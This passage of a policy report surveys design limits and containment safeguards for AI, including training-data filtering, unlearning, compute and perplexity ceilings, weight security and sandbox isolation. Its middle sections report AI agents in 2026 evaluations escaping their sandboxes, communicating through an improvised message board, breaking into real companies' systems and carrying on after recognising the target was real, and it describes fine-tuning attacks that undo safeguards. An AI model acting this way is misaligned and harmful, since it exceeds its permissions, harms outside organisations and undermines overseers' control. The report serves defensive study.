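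The order reflects how much each measure depends on what happens after the product leaves the factory. A guard has to be maintained, and a warning works only if the user heeds it every time, but once the designer has removed a danger, safety no longer depends on either.

Chemical engineers know this idea from Trevor Kletz, a British safety adviser, who summed it up in the title of a 1978 article, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. In 1974, an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people. The plant held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid because each pass through the reactors converted only a small part of it. Kletz argued that engineers should look for a process that needs a smaller amount of dangerous material before adding alarms and barriers. The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, strengthened his case. Thousands of people died after a pesticide plant leaked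 methyl isocyanate, which the plant made only as a step towards its product and didn't need to store by the tonne. Several protective systems around the tank were out of use that night.

A design limit on an AI system is like the narrow slot or the smaller tank, while a developer's terms of use are more like the printed warning. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous questions, is harder to classify because it is part of the model's weights. By Kletz's standard it is a guard, since the dangerous knowledge remains in the weights too.

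In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a related criticism of safety cases for AI, which mostly rely on tests of the finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during testing. For AI, one example they give of such a decision is changing a model's initial training to limit what it can do with dangerous weapons.

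The comparison with chemical plants is imperfect because the pesticide's buyers did not want methyl isocyanate, whereas many people have good uses for the knowledge in a dangerous AI model. Design limits on AI therefore tend to make it less useful, and much of the argument about them is over how much less.

### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from the text used in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Before this stage, a filter removes documents on a dangerous subject from the text. This is difficult because there may be hundreds of millions of documents. Checking each one carefully costs too much, while filtering only by suspicious words removes a lot of harmless biology.

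In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined a keyword filter with a classifier. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. The rest went to the classifier, a small program trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the main model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

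The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). One model learned from unfiltered text. For another, the team filtered with the keyword list alone, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. For a third, they added the classifier in the final stage, which let them keep many of the harmless documents and drop only 5.0%.

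A public multiple-choice test measured the effect of filtering. It covers biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. The unfiltered model got about half the questions right, compared with a quarter for guessing. Filtering suppressed this knowledge about as well as the best safeguards developers can add after training.

The larger difference appeared when the team attacked the models by training them further. A few hundred steps are usually enough to undo a safeguard that the developer added after the original training. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the forbidden subject, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards withstood.

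It is still a small amount of text. The original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many. A state or a rich company could keep training for much longer. The result therefore suggests that filtering greatly increases the resources needed to restore the knowledge, but doesn't make restoring it impossible.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects after filtering. This is good evidence that a filter needn't make a model worse at history or arithmetic, but a virologist may need exactly the facts that the filter removed. The models were also small and, as the team says, not meant to compete with the best of their size, so the tests may not have revealed losses that would matter in a stronger model.

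Filtering has a clearer weakness when the user's question or a document fetched by a search tool supplies the missing facts. A filtered model could still use facts it could not recall, because filtering had left its ability to understand new material. The team found that circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped with this problem. But none of the defences they tried held up when an attacker both retrained the model and gave it documents.

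Filtering training data protects best against novices who don't know what to look for, and least against experts who already have the relevant papers and want help understanding them. If the model has a search tool, the developer also needs some control over what the tool can fetch.

### Newer results on filtering

Dangerous knowledge is sometimes scattered through documents about other things. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps of it in a few of its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. In one version, they let the model read the tokens marked for filtering but not learn to predict them. In another, they replaced each marked token with a blank.

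Their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak to have dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in, they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. At the largest size, the model with blanked-out tokens was so poor at predicting medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored no better than chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

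The 7,000 figure measures how little medicine the model learned from the filtered text, not how much an attacker would have to spend to teach it medicine from a textbook. When Rathi and Radford tested retraining, they found filtering ten times as robust as a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

Two other findings from the study bear on whether a frontier developer could use the method. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging, although frontier models are so much larger that the trend might not continue. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. Earlier work, by contrast, found that models that saw less offensive language in training were harder to teach how to respond to it. A developer may thus be able to filter a subject and still train the model to refuse questions about it.

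Filtering has had more mixed results outside the laboratory. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a finding that one implementation of filtering did not work for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published. It adds that developers often don't report how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter works and another fails. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal details, sexual content and duplicate text, but leaves filters tailored to "individual harms" for the future. When a developer says it filters its data, regulators should therefore ask which subjects the filter covers and whether anyone has tried to retrain the model on them.

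A capable model may also be able to work out some of what the filter removed, because models can sometimes infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of evidence. *Open Technical Problems* lists how far they can do this as an unsolved question. A model that reasons better might need fewer pieces, which would work against the favourable trend that Rathi and Radford found.

Filtering training data seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Instructions for making pathogens appear in a fairly distinct set of documents, but deception appears in novels, histories and court reports, and a developer can hardly remove them all. Hacking knowledge is hard to filter out because so much of it is also needed to write software. Filtering therefore helps mainly against biological and chemical misuse and does little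 to prevent loss of control.

An ordinary test may not reveal that a training-data filter has failed. Testers are more likely to discover the failure by giving the model the papers the filter removed, or by retraining it briefly, and seeing its scores jump. By then the developer has paid for the training, so it makes sense to try the filter on small models first.

### Removing knowledge after training

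A developer that finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model could filter the data and retrain, but training a frontier model is expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove knowledge from a trained model, which they call machine unlearning. These methods generally adjust the weights until the model does badly on a chosen subject while still doing well on everything else.

When a model fails a test after unlearning, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the model but no longer appear in its answers. Unlearning is a design limit like filtering if it removes the knowledge, and one more guard if it only hides it. Most of the evidence suggests that the knowledge is hidden. Rathi and Radford, reviewing earlier work, conclude that current methods fail after an attacker retrains the model for a few steps, and that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model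 has it.

Fast relearning is the best sign that an attempt to remove knowledge from a model has failed. If the model relearns a subject much faster than a model that never encountered it, the attempt probably didn't erase very much. O'Brien and colleagues have published models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, which researchers can use for this comparison.

Evidence that unlearning methods are durable is weak, partly because a test covers only the attacks that the testers tried, and a method that survives those can still fail against another. A method's inventors also have less reason than an attacker to keep looking for an attack that works. A developer's claim of durability would be more convincing if outsiders had chosen their own attacks and the developer had published how much effort those outsiders put in.

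Unlearning is more useful when nobody outside the company can retrain the model, so unlike a true design limit, it offers little protection if the weights are stolen.

### Limits on agency and scope

Developers can also limit what a system does, regardless of what it knows. Many companies are building agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions over many steps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes an alternative called "Scientist AI". One part of the system would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would not try to bring about any particular outcome.

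The Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues would have no aims of its own, and so no reason to deceive its overseers or copy itself to another computer. They would use it for scientific research and to check agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would do harm, and software would block the action if the chance was too high. It would be much less useful against misuse, since an honest answer about how to poison a reservoir would help someone who wanted to do it.

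Developers can also limit a system by building it for one narrow task. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins can't hack a bank or manipulate its operator, however accurate its predictions become. Narrow tools can still be dangerous within their field, because someone could search for poisons with a program built to find medicines.

The usual objection to non-agents is that agents are more useful. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that a system which only gives advice will lose to one that acts, because a person has to read the advice and carry it out. He added that an agent can become more intelligent by choosing what to look up and which calculations to run. AI companies now sell agents that write and run code, and use them in their own research, which supports his argument about competition. Non-agents will probably survive it only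 if a law or an agreement protects them, or if customers just need answers, as a hospital that wants a diagnosis may.

A second difficulty is that people can easily turn a non-agent into an agent. A short program could query the system for the command most likely to achieve some goal, run that command, feed back the result and repeat. Together, the program and the system would pursue the goal, even though the system only answered questions. Because a person would have chosen the goal, the risk would come from misuse and accidents more than from hidden aims. But if the system is prompted to predict what a brilliant and ruthless strategist would do next, a good predictor will supply the strategist's plan, which might serve a goal that nobody chose.

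Unlike filtering, a limit on agency depends on who can run the system and what they can connect it to. If the limit failed, the developer would see long chains of questions in its logs, each containing the result of the previous one. If training had given the system aims after all, a warning sign would be that its answers became less accurate when people were going to act on them.

### Ceilings on computing power

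All these limits require somebody to name the danger in advance, whether it is a subject to filter out or a kind of behaviour to avoid. A ceiling on how powerful a system may become does not require this, because it is meant to keep developers from building systems with abilities that nobody has foreseen, including those that might lead to loss of control. The ceiling can be defined in several ways.

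| Ceiling on | What an inspector would measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Data centres or chips | Better use of existing chips |
| Training | Calculations used to train a model | More efficient training methods |
| Prediction | How well a model predicts a fixed text | Abilities added after pretraining |
| Capability | Scores on chosen tasks | Abilities that nobody tests or that the model hides |

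Computing power is the easiest to count, because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) describe how governments had already begun to use it as a means of governing AI. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a language model is

Calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each model that O'Brien and colleagues trained took about 2.3 × 10²² floating-point operations (6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, over 400 times as many.

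The European compute threshold triggers extra duties for models trained above it, whereas a ceiling would forbid training them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds of this kind as an imperfect but useful way to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny.

Some proposed treaties would limit the size of AI training runs worldwide. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Members would track AI chips and ban research that could make the limit useless. Other proposals would build the limit into the chips, with tamper-proof counters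 or licences that expire.

A cruder approach is to limit the construction of data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop new construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. It wouldn't prevent anyone from training a more powerful model in existing data centres.

The main technical objection to a ceiling on computing is that training methods improve. Suppose researchers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer under a fixed ceiling could train a model that would once have taken eight times the permitted amount, possibly one with the abilities the ceiling was meant to prevent. To hold capability constant, the regulator would have to halve the ceiling every year, and eventually the rule would cover ordinary university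 computers.

Supporters can answer that a ceiling still gains time. The treaty proposal would also ban some research to slow the improvement in methods, though inspectors would find research much harder to monitor than chips. Another response is to limit something closer to capability.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The test runs through a text that the model has never seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens,

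log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Lower is better. If a model gave every correct token a 50% chance, its log-perplexity would be 0.69.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives the results:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
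| About 0.91 | GPT-4 and reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Regular solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68 but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea. However, Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

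The proposal partly answers the objection about efficiency. If a better method lets a developer reach 0.70 with half the computing, the score is still 0.70. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, making this point.

Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words. Model A divides them into 1,000 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.90 per token, while model B divides them into 1,500 tokens and has 0.60. Each has a total of 900, so they predict the passage equally well, but B appears much closer to a limit of 0.55. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) warns that a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models appear closer to the limit in the same way, since they use more tokens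 per word. Dividing the total by the number of characters would correct for this, but not for differences in training data. A model trained on code like OpenAI's would still have an advantage on OpenAI's sample.

According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges a more serious gap. Training a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity, so two models with the same score could differ widely in how dangerous they are. He also notes that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. Enforcing a limit would therefore require the most precise measurement for the most capable models, where a mistake would matter most.

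A developer might also cheat. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a company could easily worsen its score while barely affecting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be easier to game, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone isn't enough.

Stein-Perlman objects to capability limits more generally. If companies stop at an agreed capability level but keep improving their methods, the improvements accumulate, and progress could jump when the limit ends or when a rival steals the methods. He would rather limit computing, including what companies use for research. But efficiency gains also weaken a fixed limit on computing, so they are an argument against both kinds of limit.

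### A ban on superintelligence

Pachocki's limit would be voluntary and temporary, whereas Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar want a permanent one in law. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office dated 3 September 2026, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The announcement followed the escape of more than 1,000 OpenAI agents from a safety exercise. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

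*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defines superintelligence as an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the rules would face "the corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

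A short program can turn a non-agentic system into an agent, but the words "easily be modified" would prevent a developer from escaping the ban by leaving that program off. The rest of the first definition is harder to apply. Frontier models already outperform most people on many written tests, so a court would have to decide how many tasks count as a broad range and which humans to compare with. The second definition is closer to the catastrophe the sponsors fear, but nobody could safely test for it by letting a system try.

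The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. The techniques for this may not work. Resistance to shutdown would be hard to remove by filtering the training data, because it is a behaviour that isn't confined to documents on one subject, and attempts to remove capabilities after training have had poor results. If removal fails, the agency's only reliable options would be to keep the model contained or delete it.

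### Verification and lost benefits

Ceilings are of limited use if rivals can break them in secret. In 2025 several RAND experts raised this problem with a plan for states to deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They noted that states had struggled to gauge the progress of rivals' nuclear programmes and that AI software would be even harder to track, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025).

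A limit on capability is harder to enforce than a limit on computing. To enforce a limit on computing, inspectors need to find large groups of chips and check what they are doing, but they don't need to know how intelligent a rival's model is. Enforcing a limit on perplexity or test scores requires access to the model itself, which a government may refuse to give. As training becomes more efficient, though, limits on computing also become harder to enforce, because smaller training runs are easier to hide.

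Ceilings also sacrifice more benefits than filters do, because they hold back useful abilities along with dangerous ones. IFP, an American think tank, says slower progress could delay benefits such as economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. Suppose that more capable AI would save a million lives a year and that a ceiling delays it by three years. Three million people would die who could have been saved. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the ceiling would have to lower its chance by more than 0.3 percentage points to save more lives, on average, than are lost to the delay. But a ceiling that restrains only careful developers may raise that chance.

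Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a complete halt to advanced AI development. In an essay that Common Dreams reported on 30 November 2026, he argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely. He favours slowing down instead, with measures such as waiting periods. The sponsors of the ban reply that slowing down isn't enough if we are heading for a cliff. Their bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban, so that other countries wouldn't build advanced AI first. This would address Amodei's worry about authoritarian states only if compliance could be verified, since a ban that bound only the United States would leave those states free to continue.

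A conditional ceiling is a compromise because society gives up a model's benefits only once there is a specific reason to. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, a promise to delay work on a model if it reaches a capability threshold before the required safeguards are ready. IFP similarly proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research and encouraging companies that exceed them to move computing and staff elsewhere, for example to new applications of existing models.

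This kind of limit works only if somebody notices that its condition has been met. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, also quoted by Common Dreams, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might be, and that approving individual models could give official approval to reckless development. Their argument supports a simple ceiling set well below the feared capability, although a lower ceiling gives up more of the benefits.

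The condition for lifting a ceiling is just as hard to write. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes an appeal to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Pachocki would instead require a concrete advance in monitoring, which is easier to check but might not be enough. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone yet knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a ceiling could last indefinitely under a strict condition or end before the danger has passed under a loose one.

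## Safeguards in the surrounding infrastructure

A developer that can't yet show that a model is safe can still put structural safeguards around it, meant to hold even if the model behaves badly. These safeguards matter because behavioural tests can miss problems. After its models broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe.

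Some safeguards protect a model's weights, isolate the environment where it runs, or limit what employees may do alone. Others are built into the chips that run the model or applied by companies that sell what an attacker would need.

### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes every control that the developer runs on its own servers, such as filters, monitoring and account bans. The developer can repair its network afterwards, but nobody can recall the copy, as with published weights. Very large models are a partial exception because, as the American telecommunications agency NTIA notes, they are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive takedown requests. Such requests may stop a criminal who has to rent chips, but they won't stop a state that owns its own.

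*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines the five security levels that are the usual scale for weight security. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and estimates which attackers could carry out each one.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
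| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Thieves look for the easiest route, so a network that could resist a state agency does little to protect a model's weights if a researcher keeps a copy on a laptop. Securing weights therefore largely means limiting how many copies exist, where they are stored, and how many people have access to them.

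The size of a model's weights also helps the defender. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. The text it sends to users is tiny by comparison, so a data centre can limit outgoing data and still serve them. If the limit were 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 20 days and would block every customer. A thief who used only 1% of it to avoid notice would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Compressing the weights would shorten both times, and the limit would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

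No outsider can say with confidence which level any developer has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, notes that the companies' actual levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and offers only a personal estimate. Companies do publish lists of measures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. It does not assign these measures a RAND level. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it said that they were not meant to stop highly sophisticated insiders or states that targeted it specifically, which would put the aim at roughly level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels as recommendations, but doesn't show that the company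 has met them.

A developer that claimed in 2026 to be safe from the most capable states would have been claiming Level 5 security, which specialists were still working out how to build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published that May, is a first version of a standard for it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national effort to reach it.

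Even perfect weight security would leave the developer's methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* counts 44 ways to steal them and points out that weights are a single file that can be locked up, while know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads. A short conversation can give some of it away. A state that steals a method still has to find the chips and train its own model, so protecting the weights gains time even when the method leaks.

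### Isolating training and tests

Developers often run a model in a sandbox while they train it or test its dangerous abilities. Good isolation requires cutting off the sandbox's internet access, including any route through another connected machine. The model must not hold passwords that work elsewhere or be able to change the sandbox's boundary. Copies that are supposed to work separately must also be unable to leave each other messages.

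Someone then has to check these safeguards, preferably before the test begins. In 2026, developers saw the consequences of using sandboxes that were weaker than they thought or not sealed at all.

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, with its usual safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sandbox used, which staff had tested and validated. The agents were supposed to work without internet access and mostly without contact with one another, but neither restriction held. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and obtained credentials and some private data.

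In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that removing a direct internet connection is not enough if a system can reach shared services that might lead outside. It now requires two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and the other in the wider computing cluster. It has also begun to restrict or replace the supporting services and to stop systems from altering their own network boundaries. The new design assumes that an attacker will break some part of it, which follows an old principle of safety engineering. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal.

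Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in an environment run by an outside testing company, Irregular. Both companies believed the environment was offline, and the models were told so, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations, apparently treating most of what they found as part of the exercise. The earliest cases dated from April, but nobody noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed either.

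Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. But a single test of the connection before the first run could have shown that the environment was online. Checking the barrier directly can therefore take much less work than looking for evidence that something has crossed it.

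The same fault affected other developers. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August that its models had also reached the public internet during a test by Irregular and had broken into a real website. A day later, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes Irregular as calling this "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. One supplier's mistake had removed the barrier for four developers, a real example of the shared-cause failures that make layers of defence weaker than they look.

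Irregular knew about security. Its chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, according to the company's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular later said it had fixed all known issues and was preparing guidance on containment. Google's head of security engineering told Eastern Eye that Google's testing partner had changed its processes (*How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*).

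KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed its case only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it hadn't needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped by itself. But Gemini stopped only after entering the companies' systems, so the isolation had already failed. By contrast, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company and carried on.

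Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep the models offline by default and to verify that they are offline before every evaluation. Before the test, partners should also have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. During the test, a monitor should end any run that leaves the agreed scope. For its own tests, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks apparent escape attempts before they run.

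Partners must also confirm that the task is possible, because an impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to look for ways out of its test environment. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

Better instructions help too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for customers reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. These measures cost little, but instructions work only if the model follows them, so they can't replace the barrier.

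Some tests can't be sealed off without losing their purpose. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access when the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. In such tests, safety depends heavily on how quickly a monitor can intervene. OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the monitor would handle a different incident, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from this one.

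### Organisational barriers

Alerts are of little use unless people act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the test that later caused the breach, but advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, they took a compromised service offline after a more serious alert. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

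Either a better sandbox or a rule about who could stop the test might have prevented the breach. OpenAI is now specifying who may halt a run and who may approve restarting it. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The decision to restart deserves as much care as the decision to stop, because in July the company restarted its tests before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing.

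Someone whose deadline depends on a run is badly placed to decide whether to stop it, so someone else should have that authority. Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety frameworks often mention a power to pause without specifying who holds it. Outside evaluators could help. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. This access lets them notice a problem, but they would need separate authority to stop a run.

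People also tend to dismiss alerts because most are false. Suppose a monitor had watched Anthropic's 141,006 runs, caught all six break-ins and wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand. Staff would have received 147 alerts, 141 of them false. After the first few dozen, a tired reviewer might well dismiss the rest without checking them. Something like this happened in Anthropic's training, where reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed exercises as false alarms, and the company is tightening the criteria for dismissal. Still, at half an hour each, reviewing the 141 false alerts would have taken about 70 hours, which is worth spending to stop six break-ins.

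Two-person approval requires two employees to agree before anyone can copy the weights or open a sandbox, so a criminal can't succeed by bribing one of them, and one person's typing error is less likely to cause a disaster. Anthropic included such a rule for access to its weights in the protections it announced in 2025. Such a rule fails if the two employees collude, if a hacker controls both accounts, or if the second person approves everything without looking. The last is the most likely, especially when AI agents produce requests faster than people can read them.

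Limiting permissions reduces what can go wrong when approval fails. An agent that formats spreadsheets doesn't need an administrator's password, and most employees don't need access to the weights. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed a login shared by many research tasks from new tasks, after agents had misused it. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

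Strengthening these safeguards takes many people away from other projects. Starting in April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the targets for returning to their usual work. But Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the break-ins occurred.

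### Controls in chips and data centres

Developers' internal rules don't bind a thief or a rival government. Controls in the hardware might, because anyone who runs a frontier model needs many specialised chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) proposes building mechanisms into AI chips that would help governments enforce rules on their use. Some of the proposed mechanisms are much closer to working than others.

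Checking a chip's location is among the most practical. A trusted server sends the chip a puzzle that only a secret key inside the chip can solve, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

If the reply takes a hundredth of a second, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the key or sending a signal faster than light. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built similar location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips.

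Some chips can keep a model encrypted while it runs and prove to an outsider which software they are running. This could protect the model's weights from a data centre's own staff, and in principle let inspectors confirm that a developer was following a rule without seeing its secrets. But current versions are a weak defence against the chip's owner. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access and inexpensive equipment to extract the keys this protection depends on.

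More ambitious designs, such as the expiring licences and tamper-proof counters proposed for enforcing limits on computing, remain mostly at the research stage. A new chip takes years to design, and chips already in use would operate without these controls until their owners replaced them.

Industry's main objection is that a remote control built for a government is also a target for its enemies. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no "kill switches" or backdoors, since hackers could use them too. Chinese regulators had summoned the company a few days earlier over suspicions that its chips already contained some, so even a rumour of such controls can reduce sales. The objection is strong against a remote shutdown, because a successful attacker could disable hospitals and banks along with the intended target. It is weaker against a location check, which can't turn anything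 off. But the check does reveal where a customer's chips are, and buyers may reasonably suspect that a government would go on to require more intrusive controls.

Cloud companies can do some monitoring of AI training without new hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) suggests that providers could verify large customers' identities and watch for very large training runs. Providers already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and they can learn a good deal from this without reading the customer's data. Customers could avoid these checks by splitting a run between providers or buying their own chips.

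### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Safeguards can also block the physical steps needed to turn an AI model's advice into harm. Someone building a virus from a model's instructions will usually need DNA, which laboratories commonly buy from companies that make it to order. These companies can refuse dangerous orders regardless of which model, if any, helped the customer.

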